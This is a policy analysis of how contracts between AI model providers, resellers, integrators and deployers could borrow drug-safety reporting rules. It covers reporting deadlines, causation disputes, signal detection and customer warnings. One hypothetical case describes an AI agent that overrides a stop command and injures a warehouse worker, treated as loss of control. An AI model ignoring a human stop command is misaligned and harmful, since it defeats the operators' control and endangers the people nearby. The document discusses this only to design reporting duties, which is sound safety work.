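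*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes a single system at fault and a one-to-one link between cause and harm. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. It also cites a cyberattack in which the attacker split the work into tasks, each of which looked innocent to the AI model carrying it out. In such cases, there may be no single malfunction that looks reportable.

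The objection is only partly right about the draft's test. Several malfunctions can each be necessary for the same harm, and each would then count as a cause. For example, the speech recognition tool might mishear "chest" and the model might then underrate the remaining symptoms. Both malfunctions meet the test if either system working properly would have saved the caller. The test fails when either fault alone would have been enough to cause the death, because each supplier could then truthfully say that the caller would have died even if its own system had worked. The test also works poorly for harm that builds up from many small interactions, as in the fuel market.

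A contract can avoid this problem by asking which components *may* have contributed and allowing more than one answer. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, the reporter can list several systems and mark each as the main contributor or an additional one. The reporter can then choose any number of suspected factors, including the data, the model, the deployment, user behaviour and gaps in governance. "Unknown" is also an option.

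### When the parties disagree

When people disagree about a case, the drug industry's rule is that a company may add to the reporter's suspicion but may not cancel it. The European Medicines Agency's 2014 text of Module VI applies this to three situations. If a patient suspects a drug and the patient's doctor disagrees, the case remains a suspected reaction. If a company disagrees with a reporter about causation in a study, it may not downgrade the case. A company also may not change an event from serious to non-serious if the reporter considers it serious. In disputes about causation, the report includes both opinions.

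Later documents support the same approach. According to Hartmann's 2021 slides, a company reporting to regulators may generally upgrade a causality assessment but not downgrade it, and should presume a link if the reporter gives no opinion. Under the 2025 ICH guideline, a study report can go forward if either the reporter or the company suspects a link. Clinical trial rules also forbid the sponsor from downgrading the investigating doctor's assessment.

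The rule exists because the company has an interest in concluding that its product was not at fault, and a single case rarely contains enough evidence to settle the question. Keeping a mistaken suspicion on file does little harm, but wrongly dismissing one may hide the first example of a real risk. The company may still reach its own conclusion if it gives its reasons.

Under the rule, if an integrator suspects a fault in the model, the model provider could reply that the prompt was at fault, but it could not close the case or reclassify it as a customer error. The record would show the suspected model fault, the provider's disagreement and its reasons.

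Second, the integrator could not rule out the model as a cause on its own. Under the 2014 text, a report is excluded for lack of a suspected reaction only if the reporter has explicitly ruled out a causal link *and* the company agrees. By analogy, the model would remain a suspect component until the integrator and the provider both agreed that it had played no part. An integrator that blamed its own prompt would still have to tell the provider about the death. This duty would fill much of the gap in the AI Act, which will require the integrator to report the death to an authority but not to the model provider.

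The main objection to keeping every complaint open is volume. A drug company handles reports about a limited number of medicines, while a model provider may have hundreds of thousands of customers, many of them with badly written prompts, so important complaints could get lost. The parties could limit the rule to serious events and near misses that could have caused serious harm, and let the provider handle the rest in bulk. A provider may also worry that a court will treat an open suspicion as a sign of guilt, so the contract should state that a report is not an admission of fault and that an open suspicion is not a finding.

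### The emergency call from intake to triage

The morning after the death, a shift supervisor at the emergency service hears from the hospital and looks up the call. The supervisor sends the integrator a preservation notice with the time of the call, then a report. The report includes the supervisor's role and contact details, the name of the assistant, and a description of the patient as a woman in her sixties. In the event field, the supervisor writes that the assistant showed the call as low priority, that the caller waited 11 minutes and that she died. Under suspected causes, the supervisor writes, "I think the software put her too low."

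The report is now valid, although nobody at the emergency service knows which model was involved. The integrator finds the request in its log and adds the model version, the prompt and the transcript to the report. Because zero retention was on, this log holds the only copy of the exchange, so the integrator suspends automatic deletion. It then sends the request identifier to the reseller, which confirms the version and forwards the notice to the model provider. The provider stores that version and discloses that it updated the model nine days earlier, but marks the details of the update as withheld.

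The integrator's safety officer begins triage. The event is serious because the caller died, and unexpected because the manual lists lower accuracy on noisy lines but not deaths. The supervisor's suspicion of a causal link is enough to keep the case open.

An engineer at the integrator then points out that all the nearby ambulances were busy, and thinks the ranking made no difference. The provider reads the transcript and blames the prompt's instruction to give visible injuries more weight than breathlessness. The safety officer records both opinions but does not change the case's seriousness rating or the list of suspect components. The integrator and the provider agree to run the transcript on both versions of the model, and the emergency service asks a doctor to judge whether an earlier ambulance would have helped.

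### A clause for intake and triage

The following wording adapts the drug rules to AI and would produce that sequence. A lawyer would need to fit it to the governing law and the agreement's other deadlines.

1. A party that suspects that the product contributed to harm, or could have done so, must report the event to the integrator. It does not need proof.
2. A report is valid if it identifies a reporter, an affected person or system, the product and an event. A near miss needs no affected person. A report remains valid if the model version or the logs are missing.
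3. The integrator must keep the reporter's own words, add the model version and configuration, and send every serious event, and every near miss that could have caused serious harm, to the model provider, through the reseller if necessary.
4. A party may withhold information that the law or a duty of confidence protects. It must state what it has withheld and why, and offer the evidence in another form where it can.
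5. On receiving a report or a preservation notice, each party must preserve the records listed for it in the schedule until the case closes. The model provider must keep the model version in a form that it can run.
6. The integrator must assess seriousness, expectedness and causation, in that order. If in doubt, it must treat the event as serious, unexpected and possibly related to the product.
7. No party may downgrade another party's assessment of seriousness or suspicion of a cause. A party that disagrees must add its opinion and its reasons to the report.
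8. The model remains a suspect component until the integrator and the model provider agree in writing that it played no part.
9. A report, or a suspicion recorded in one, is not an admission of fault.

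## Timelines: dividing a legal deadline between the parties

The intake clause specifies who reports what, but not by when. If a company has ten days by law to report a death, the time other parties spend on the case may count against those ten days. The contract therefore has to set a time limit for each party, and the parties need to know when the legal period begins.

### When the clock starts

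Day zero is the date from which a reporting deadline runs. Under the European Medicines Agency's ICH guideline, it is the date on which any member of the licence holder's staff, whether a receptionist or a safety officer, has enough information for a valid case. The licence holder then has 15 calendar days to report a serious and unexpected reaction.

The clock also starts when a contractual partner acting on the licence holder's behalf learns of the event. If the Portuguese distributor's sales representative hears about the liver failure on Monday and tells the German licence holder on Thursday, the German company has already lost three days. The cardiologist may have known for weeks, but that does not start the clock, because doctors do not act for the company.

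The guideline allows local rules to differ. Singer and colleagues explain that in Japan the count can restart when the Japanese partner receives the report, while other countries count from the date the first partner received it. If a German company learns of a reaction on 1 March and tells its Japanese partner on 10 March, a 15-day limit ends on 25 March in Japan and on 16 March elsewhere. Agreements that cover several countries tend to follow the strictest rule, which usually means the earliest day zero.

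The choice of rule also affects who has a reason to hurry. A licence holder whose deadline starts when its partner learns of an event will insist on fast reports. If only its own knowledge counts, a partner's slowness has no legal consequences for it, although the delay may still harm patients.

Online reports need their own rule for when the clock starts. On a website or app the company controls, the clock starts when someone posts enough information, even if no employee has read it. When a company reviews data from a platform it does not control, the clock starts when the reviewer identifies a valid case. *ICH E2D and ICH E2B updates* (van Haren, Touraille and Paternoster-Howe, 2025) reports that the 2025 revision clarified these rules as part of an update for newer sources such as social media.

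An AI agreement could adopt both rules. If a call-taker described a death in the assistant's feedback form on Friday night, day zero would be that Friday, even if the integrator did not open the form until Monday. For a suspicious pattern in the integrator's logs, day zero would be the day a reviewer recognised it, because nobody can read every log as it arrives.

New information can start a new reporting period. Under the ICH guideline, when a case turns out to be serious, day zero becomes the date the company receives the information that shows this. A correction that adds no new information leaves day zero unchanged. Suppose the emergency service records a low ranking as a near miss, and 11 days later the hospital reports that the delay left the caller with brain damage. Under a 15-day limit, the original date would leave four days to report, while the new date gives the full 15. The period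 has to run from the hospital's message because, if it ran from the integrator's reassessment, the integrator could gain time by delaying the reassessment.

### What drug companies agree with each other

Companies rarely disclose how much time they give their partners. Singer and colleagues surveyed the 20 member companies of TransCelerate in what they believe may be the first benchmark of its kind. Eighteen responded, with data from 378 agreements. Of these, 267 set a number of days for exchanging cases from clinical trials, and 326 did so for cases from medicines already on the market. Many agreements covered both.

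Each company could submit up to 30 agreements, a cap meant to keep any one company from dominating the results. For each agreement, it gave the days by which it and its partner had to send each other case reports. A third party anonymised and pooled the answers. The analysis excluded any exchange day that fewer than five companies reported and used only descriptive statistics.

| Type of case | Most common exchange days | Share of agreements |
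|---|---|---|
| Trial: fatal or life-threatening, with a suspected link to the drug | 4 and 5 | 79% in both directions |
| Trial: other serious events with a suspected link | 8, 9 and 10 | 72% to the partner, 69% from the partner |
| On the market: serious | Spread between 1 and 15, plus 30 | Not given |
| On the market: non-serious | Spread between 1 and 60 | Not given |

The paper suggests that trial deadlines vary less because the rules for trials are more alike across countries. In the EU and the US, the company running a trial generally has 7 days to report an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious ones. For fatal or life-threatening reactions, a company that receives the report on day 4 or 5 and also has to file it has two or three days left. For other serious reactions, receiving the report between days 8 and 10 leaves five to seven days.

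Partnerships for marketed medicines take more forms. A distributor often gets a short deadline because the licence holder needs the remaining time to file. When both partners hold licences, each needs the other's reports in time to meet its own obligations, which makes negotiation harder. A company also wants cases earlier if it sends them on to another department or an outside contractor, or if it repeats its partner's assessment. Very large numbers of cases, for example from a pandemic vaccination programme, can make short deadlines impractical.

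The spread was especially wide for non-serious cases, which the paper treats as a sign that companies interpret the rules differently. A simpler reason may be that EU law allows 90 days for these reports, so exchanges on day 3 and day 60 can both comply.

The survey has several limits. Its questions did not cover which countries, products or kinds of partnership the agreements involved, or how each company defined day zero. "Day 5" could run from different starting points, and the answers could be in calendar or business days. The figures for marketed medicines count companies, not agreements, so a company that used a term in one unusual contract counts the same as a company that uses it routinely. All the respondents belong to one consortium. The survey recorded what the contracts required, but not whether partners met the deadlines.

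### The deadline arithmetic

The time limits along a reporting chain have to fit inside the legal deadline, with some time to spare:

t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ < D − m

Here D is the legal deadline, counted from day zero, and m is a safety margin for problems such as a public holiday or a failed email. Each t is the longest time the contract allows for one step, including the work on the report and the handover. The first step belongs to the party whose knowledge starts the clock. In the last step, the filer prepares and submits the report.

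The parties should add up the maximum times the contract allows, not the times they usually need. Three parties that normally take six days in total can still miss a ten-day deadline if the contract allows each of them four.

The time limits drug companies set for exchanging reports are therefore a poor template for AI. Most of the surveyed agreements divide the time between two companies, with one handover. The emergency call example involves four parties and three handovers. If each handover took the four or five days common for fatal trial cases, the report would take 12 to 15 days to reach the model provider.

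### The emergency call and the ten-day limit

Once *Article 73* of the AI Act applies to the assistant, the integrator will have at most 10 days to report the death. The period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. Here the integrator is the provider and the emergency service is the deployer.

The words "where applicable" can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, the integrator's ten days start when the emergency service becomes aware of the incident, if the service learns of it before the integrator does. On the other, the service's awareness matters only when the service has to file in the integrator's place. The article gives some support to the second reading, since it uses the same words when it allows the provider or the deployer to *submit* an incomplete first report.

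The European Commission's draft guidance is inconsistent about when the time limits start. One passage counts all three from when the provider became aware, but another counts the two-day limit from when the "provider/deployer" became aware. A contract should assume the stricter reading, which shortens the integrator's time by at most a day if the emergency service reports within 24 hours.

Day zero is then the morning when the shift supervisor hears from the hospital and connects the death to the low ranking. The table compares two schedules in which the integrator waits for the model provider's reply before filing. To leave a one-day margin, the steps must take less than nine days in total.

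| Step | Schedule that meets the limit | Schedule that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency service reports to the integrator | 1 day (ends on day 1) | 4 days (day 4) |
| Integrator triages the case and contacts the reseller | 1 day (day 2) | 4 days (day 8) |
| Reseller forwards it to the model provider | 1 day (day 3) | 4 days (day 12) |
| Model provider checks its records and replies | 2 days (day 5) | 4 days (day 16) |
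| Integrator completes the report and files it | 2 days (day 7) | Same day (day 16) |

Together, the four-day periods make the report six days late, though each may sound reasonable to a company that sees only its own part of the chain. The second schedule misses the deadline on the more lenient reading too, because the integrator would become aware on day 4 and have until day 14, but would not file until day 16.

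The first schedule meets the ten-day limit but may still break the law, because after a death the integrator must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The supervisor's report already contains that suspicion. If the integrator also suspects a link, it should send the authority an incomplete report on day 1 or 2 and use the rest of the schedule to prepare the full version.

For serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. On the stricter reading, a deployer that takes the 24 hours allowed by the draft guidance leaves the system provider one day, which is too short to send questions through a reseller and get answers. If it is unclear whether the disruption is irreversible, the draft guidance still calls for an initial report.

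### A critical safety incident and New York's 72 hours

The emergency call would probably not be a critical safety incident, so we need another hypothetical case to test New York's deadline. In this one, a warehouse in New York State uses an AI agent to direct its robots. An integrator built the agent on a frontier model that it buys through a reseller. One Friday, the agent overrides a stop command, and a robot breaks a worker's arm.

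An injury caused by loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not define loss of control, so somebody has to judge whether an ignored stop command qualifies. The warehouse calls the integrator immediately, and the integrator reports the injury to the reseller on Friday at 4 pm. The reseller's contract with the model provider gives it two working days to forward safety reports, so the provider receives the report on Tuesday at 4 pm, 96 hours later.

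Whether this breaks the law depends on whose knowledge starts the 72-hour clock. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Companies that only use, license, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The integrator and the reseller therefore have no duty to file, and on a plain reading their knowledge does not start the clock. The model provider can comply by filing as late as 4 pm the following Friday, a full week after the injury.

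The result changes if the reseller receives safety reports on the model provider's behalf. US courts generally treat a company as knowing what its agent learns in the course of the agent's duties. The reporting period could then start at 4 pm on Friday and end at 4 pm on Monday, a day before the provider hears anything. New York could seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report.

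A contract can remove this risk by setting limits in hours that include weekends. If the reseller has 12 hours to forward the report and the provider has 36 to assess and file it, they finish within 48 hours and keep a 24-hour margin. The provider's lawyers might prefer a clause stating that the reseller does not receive reports on the provider's behalf. That might protect the provider from a penalty, but the reseller would still not forward the report until after the weekend.

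Like California, New York allows only 24 hours to alert an authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour limit could apply if the same agent were running in other warehouses.

To meet limits like these, each company needs someone on duty at all times. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, reported having a round-the-clock duty roster and a named incident commander in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. Z.ai also reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. A contract could require every party, including the reseller, to provide a similar contact.

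### Parallel notice

The parties can save the most time by receiving the first notice together. They can then work in parallel, so the time needed after that notice depends on the slowest party rather than the sum of their time limits. Suppose the parties in the failing schedule still take four days each, but the emergency service notifies the other three simultaneously on day 4. The integrator prepares its report while the reseller confirms the model version and the provider checks its records. All of them finish by day 8 instead of day 16. The contract still needs a strict limit for the party that notices the event, because parallel notice cannot shorten that first step.

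The emergency service may not know who the model provider is, so the integrator can set up one address that automatically forwards a short notice to the reseller and the provider. The preservation notice can serve as the short notice.

Singer and colleagues go further and suggest a single shared database. The company that receives a case would process it once, and its partners would have controlled access to the record. They also mention a blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared ledger that would let both partners trace each report, but acknowledge that it would be complex and require investment from both. An ordinary database with separate access rights would probably be enough for an AI supply chain. The integrator could hide its prompt from the model provider, and the emergency service could hide the patient's record.

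Parallel notice might start a model provider's own legal deadlines earlier, which is the provider's one good reason to resist it. A contract cannot change when a company counts as aware under a statute. But a notice containing only a time and a reference number would probably not give the provider enough facts to reasonably believe that its model had caused an injury. The provider should still have to ask for those facts promptly, because otherwise it could delay its own deadline by not answering the notice.

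### A short notice first, a full report later

Much of the delay in a chain comes from parties trying to complete a report before they send it. Several legal regimes avoid this by separating the first warning from the full account. According to the European Commission's draft guidance on NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, an organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses staged reporting.

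New York's rules suit this approach because the first report can be very short. Under the State Senate's text, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. For the warehouse injury, an employee could supply this information in an hour, without knowing why the agent ignored the stop command.

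The contract should use the same stages for reports between the companies as for reports to the authority. A party would have 24 hours to send a first notice and several more days to send the evidence. Otherwise, the reseller might wait for a complete report before forwarding anything, even if the integrator could send the authority an incomplete one.

With staged reporting, the parties may never complete the full report. Once the integrator has met the legal deadline, the emergency service's doctors have less reason to finish their assessment and the model provider has less reason to run its tests. The contract should therefore set a separate deadline for the full report and name the person who must chase it.

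### Direct filing by whoever learns first

In principle, the party that first learns of an incident could report it directly to the authority instead of passing it along the chain. EU law will partly require this, since the emergency service will have to inform both the authority and the integrator. New York's law allows members of the public to report critical safety incidents, so the warehouse or the integrator could report to the state on the day of the injury. The office that receives the reports must review those from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public.

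Direct filing by the party that first learns of an incident is the fastest way to alert an authority, but that party often has the least technical information. A warehouse operator, for example, knows that a robot hit someone but may not know which model controlled it. The operator's report also would not discharge the model provider's duty to file.

Several parties may report the same event. The European Medicines Agency's ICH guideline warns that duplicate reports make it harder to detect new risks, since an authority could mistake one injury for three. All parties should therefore include the first notice's reference number in every filing. The agreement can still name one party to send the full report and let any other party file first if waiting would endanger someone.

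Direct filing also leaves the other companies uninformed unless the filer tells them. An authority may take days to contact the model provider, and the provider may delete its records in the meantime. Direct filing therefore works best alongside parallel notice.

### Speed and false alarms

Faster reporting means acting on weaker evidence. Suppose an emergency service flags 100 unusual rankings a month, one of which contributed to serious harm. A model provider with 500 similar customers would receive 50,000 notices a month, of which 500 would involve serious harm. Its staff would soon stop reading them carefully.

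Legal thresholds help limit this problem for authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter against reports that need no action. DWT advises companies to have procedures that can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's deadline. But each party that filters reports before passing them on adds delay and may dismiss a case that another party's evidence would have confirmed.

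The contract can instead base the deadline on the possible harm. After a death, a false alarm takes up some of the other parties' staff time and requires them to store a few records. Waiting for certainty could mean that they lose evidence or that the same fault injures someone else. Waking an engineer at night over a minor error that someone has already corrected achieves little. The following limits are suggestions and do not come from a published AI contract.

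| Event | First notice to all parties | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected link to a death, serious harm or loss of control | Within 24 hours | Within 5 days |
| Near miss that could have caused serious harm | Within 3 days | Within 15 days |
| Other errors | None | Monthly summary to the integrator |

Statutory deadlines still apply if they are shorter. For the emergency call, the integrator would have the first notice by day 1 and the other parties' evidence by day 5, halfway through the AI Act's ten-day deadline.

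The parties also need a quick way to close a false alarm. If the ambulance log shows that the service dispatched help before the assistant ranked the call, the ranking cannot have delayed the dispatch. The integrator could then propose closing the case, and the others could stop preserving their records once they agree. The integrator should count closed notices, because a high number of false alarms would give the parties grounds to change the limits at their next review.

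## Pooling reports, warning other customers and correcting faults

Reports pass up the supply chain from the emergency service to the model provider, which then has to send warnings back down to its other customers. Suppose tests in the emergency call case show that the update made the model underrate breathlessness. The same update may have reached a poison helpline, an insurer's nurse line and a clinic's booking assistant. The operators of these services have had no deaths, so they have no reason to look for the fault.

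Gailmard and colleagues say one benefit of sharing reports is that developers and deployers can fix a problem in their own systems after it appears in someone else's. They cite a pilot that the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched in 2022, which warned more than 7,600 organisations about security vulnerabilities and helped mitigate more than 3 million vulnerabilities. Warnings about a model fault are harder to target. The provider can see which customers run the faulty version, but it may not know which of them use it to judge symptoms, so it has to warn them all.

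### How drug companies find signals

A signal is a pattern across many case reports that suggests a previously unknown or growing risk. The death after the low ranking is a single case, but six customers reporting that the model understates the seriousness of breathlessness would be a signal, even if no one else was harmed.

Safety staff at drug companies read new cases for anything unusual, while software compares how often each reaction appears in reports about each drug. Any pattern the software finds needs investigation, so a reviewer removes duplicates, reads the individual reports, considers whether the patients' illnesses could explain the reaction, and checks trials and published research. If the review supports the concern, the company may change the labelling, write to doctors, start a study or withdraw the drug.

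Partners selling a drug agree on a single safety database mainly because spotting a pattern of harm depends on having the cases in one place. If a distributor kept two cases of liver failure and the licence holder kept three, neither might notice the pattern.

Periodic reports make the company review the whole record, even if no single case has caused alarm. In the EU, a company normally writes one every six months for a new medicine's first two years on the market, then yearly for two years, then every three years. In each report, the company estimates how many patients have taken the medicine, totals the cases, lists the signals it has opened and closed, and judges whether the benefits still outweigh the risks.

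In an AI supply chain, the integrator would hold the main record for its own product. The model provider would pool all cases in which its model is a suspect component, across all its integrators. Each quarter, it could send its customers a report of case totals and usage for each model version, with its reasons for closing any signal. A customer that had since seen the same fault could then object to the closure.

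### The proportional reporting ratio

One of the simplest screening tools is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d))

In drug safety, the four counts are:

- a: reports of the reaction of interest for the drug of interest
- b: reports of all other reactions for that drug
- c: reports of the reaction of interest for all other drugs
- d: reports of all other reactions for all other drugs

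The ratio compares the share of one drug's reports that mention the reaction with the same share for all other drugs. A value of 1 means the shares are equal. A widely used rule flags a drug-reaction pair if it has at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chance alone would rarely produce a chi-squared value that high.

For AI, a model version can replace the drug, and a type of fault can replace the reaction. In this invented example, a provider compares reports about a new version with reports about older versions.

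| | Model underrated a symptom | All other faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| Older versions | c = 60 | d = 1,940 | 2,000 |

Underrated symptoms make up 15% of reports about the new version (30/200) and 3% of reports about the older ones (60/2,000). The ratio is 5, which easily passes the screening rule, so someone should read the 30 reports.

The ratio compares reports with other reports and does not account for how often customers used each version, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that the new version is five times as likely to underrate a symptom. The ratio also cannot show what caused the fault. All 30 reports might come from one integrator with a poor prompt, or from customers who started checking after a newspaper covered the death.

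The ratio can also miss real faults. It stays near 1 if the older versions underrate symptoms as often as the new one does. It also barely changes if the new version is worse at everything, because a and b rise together.

### What usage counts would add

Drug companies often have to estimate from sales how many people have taken a medicine, and sales do not show who took all of it. A model provider that charges by use already counts requests or the amount of text it processes, so it can calculate the number of reports per request.

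Suppose the older versions in the invented example handled 100 million requests. How to interpret the 30 reports about the new version then depends on how much customers used it.

| | Requests | Underrated symptoms, per million requests | Other faults, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older versions | 100 million | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| New version, light use | 10 million | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| New version, heavy use | 50 million | 0.6 | 3.4 |

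If use is light, reports of underrated symptoms are five times as frequent as before, and the provider should act. If use is heavy, they are as frequent as before, and the ratio is still 5 only because other complaints have fallen sharply.

The number of requests is an imperfect denominator because an AI agent may send dozens for one task, and the provider may not know how many concern symptoms. The integrator's count of ranked calls is better for the emergency assistant, so the contract should require both figures. Resellers would have to supply counts for their own customers. If customers download an open model and run it themselves, nobody has the total. Even with a good denominator, the calculated rate will be too low if some faults go unreported.

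Usage counts also let a provider test for signals continuously. Gailmard and colleagues cite the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US monitoring system, as evidence that repeating the analysis as data arrive finds signals faster. A model provider could run these tests daily after each release, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra false alarms from repeated testing.

### Phases of an incident type

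Incident counts without a denominator can badly mislead, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found for self-driving cars. The paper compared incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports, with the collision reports that companies testing these cars in California must file. From 2019 to early 2025, the two series had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers used each series to classify each month's risk level, the results matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

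The number of media-reported incidents stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so the rate per mile appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. The paper attributes the incidents to growing use rather than worsening safety.

The paper sorts types of incident into six phases, using ideas from epidemic monitoring. The last column of the table below lists possible ways to use the phases in an AI agreement.

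| Phase | Meaning | Possible response under a contract |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No reports, perhaps because nobody has looked | Keep the reporting channel open |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional reports, at a low rate for the amount of use | Investigate each serious case |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Reports grow faster than use | Warn all customers and offer an earlier version |
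| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that controls have not reduced | Restrict the use or redesign the product |
| Endemic, mitigated | Reports continue at a lower rate, with less serious harm | Check that the controls survive each update |
| Rare, mitigated | Few reports, with little harm | Include totals in the periodic report |

An incident type can move backwards if a control stops working, for example because a model update undoes an earlier fix.

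The statistical models could not reliably identify the phases of self-driving incidents from media reports, so the paper recommends that experts identify them, using the models as one input. It bases this recommendation on its interpretation of the incident record and did not test an independent panel. For deepfakes, nobody counts use, so the paper estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked the main deepfake tools. A model provider's request counts would be much better evidence.

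### What the model provider would owe its customers

Once the provider confirms a fault, a notice to customers should contain:

- a description of the fault that customers can test for, with a sample input that triggers it
- the exact identifier of every affected version and the dates it was available
- interim measures, such as returning to an earlier version or having a person check certain outputs
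- the expected date of the fix, then the version that contains it and the results of the tests
- the date of any planned change to the affected versions, or of their withdrawal

For the emergency call, the provider might write that the new version underrates breathlessness when a caller also describes a visible injury. It might advise customers to return to the previous version or have a person review every case that mentions breathing until the fix arrives. The nurse line could act on this notice within an hour, without learning that anyone had died.

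Confirming a fault could take weeks, so if the provider suspects a link to a death or serious harm, it should warn customers and say that the fault is unconfirmed. A false alarm can also do harm, because a customer that returns to the old version brings back that version's errors. The customer should decide whether to switch back, because it knows its own product best.

A deployer can return to an earlier version only if the provider still offers it, and the copy the provider stores as evidence is not enough. The contract therefore needs a period when both versions are available. An emergency service that has to retest its assistant and retrain its staff could reasonably ask for 90 days, compared with the 30 days for a major version in GSA's first draft clause.

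A long notice period must not delay an urgent fix. The provider can release the fix immediately as a separate version and let customers choose when to switch, unless the old version is too dangerous to leave running. The integrator also needs that choice during any period when the AI Act bars it from altering the system.

Notices also have to reach customers the provider doesn't know. The reseller would forward them to integrators, and integrators would tell the organisations that use their products. Each recipient should confirm receipt, so that the sender can telephone any who haven't.

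### Corrective action under the AI Act

The nearest statutory duty is in *Article 20* of the EU's AI Act. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

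In the emergency call case, these duties will apply to the integrator from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. They will not apply to the model provider unless it also sells a high-risk system. The integrator can disable its assistant but cannot correct the model, and it has to warn only those who distribute or use its own product. The company behind the poison helpline would have no duty to act until it had reason to suspect a breach in its own system.

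The European Commission's *Article 53* text already requires model providers to give integrators up-to-date documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A newly confirmed weakness is arguably a limitation, so leaving it out could breach the EU AI Act. But a provider can update documentation on a web page without alerting anyone. The minimum contents listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* include the release date, architecture and licence, but not known faults or changes in behaviour.

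The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits companies that sign it to update the documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. They must also answer integrators' requests for necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. That is too slow after a death, because an integrator that asked about the update on the day the AI Act's ten-day limit for reporting to the authority began could get its answer four days after the limit expired.

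### When the model keeps changing

A provider may update a model several times a year, whereas a drug's composition rarely changes. An update can remove a fault by accident, and a later one can bring it back. If the provider closes the case when the fault disappears, customers may get no warning when it returns.

The integrator can reduce this risk by removing personal details from the fatal call's transcript and running it many times on every new version before switching to it. If the integrator agrees to share the transcript, the provider can run the same test before release and protect other customers too.

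Frequent updates also divide reports of the same fault among more versions. Twelve reports across six versions may leave only two per version, below the usual minimum of three cases. The provider should therefore screen reports both by version and across the whole model family.

For each version, the provider's record would need to contain:

- an exact identifier for the model files, and for any safety filters or hidden instructions the provider adds
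- the dates on which each commercial name referred to that version, for every reseller and region
- the number of requests it handled
- known changes in behaviour from the previous version
- for every known fault, whether tests found it, did not find it or have yet to run

The last entry needs all three options, or a customer could mistake an untested version for a safe one. The integrator needs a similar record for its prompt and code, since a new prompt can hide or expose a fault in the model.

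### Warning customers who compete

Many customers of the same model compete with each other. If the provider announced that an emergency call assistant had contributed to a death, rivals could easily guess whose product it was, especially in a country with only three suppliers. Integrators that expect this will be reluctant to report.

The notice can leave out the customer, the country and the date, and describe only the fault. It should still include a severity grade, because a description such as "may underrate breathlessness" could otherwise look like a minor quality problem. If the sample input comes from the integrator's own prompt, the provider should write a new one that triggers the same fault.

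A provider that sells its own emergency assistant also competes with the integrator. The contract can restrict case reports to the provider's safety staff and forbid the provider from using them in product development or sales, except to fix the fault. Customers would agree to a similar limit on the notices they receive, so that nobody could quote a warning in a sales pitch against a rival.

### Channels between AI companies

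Large developers already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have exchanged details of security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Legal and technical arrangements protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law. The forum explained in May 2026 that members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

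The agreement covers flaws that affect how a model is supposed to work, which could include a model underrating symptoms, but the Forum's examples are all attacks. The Forum reports that sharing has improved its members' safety and security but gives no figures. It plans to include other frontier developers next, but integrators and deployers would still receive no information directly.

Others want lessons from incidents shared more widely. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, and recommends that regulators make sure developers do so. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for incident reporting so that lessons would not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes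 international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text, in which the signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning. Their wording on alerts between AI companies is weaker. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents and other warning signs of serious harm, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they set no deadline.

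The Dutch list has nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) counts six governments and ten companies and reports that the list remains open. Amazon, Google and Meta appear on neither list. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks effective means of enforcement.

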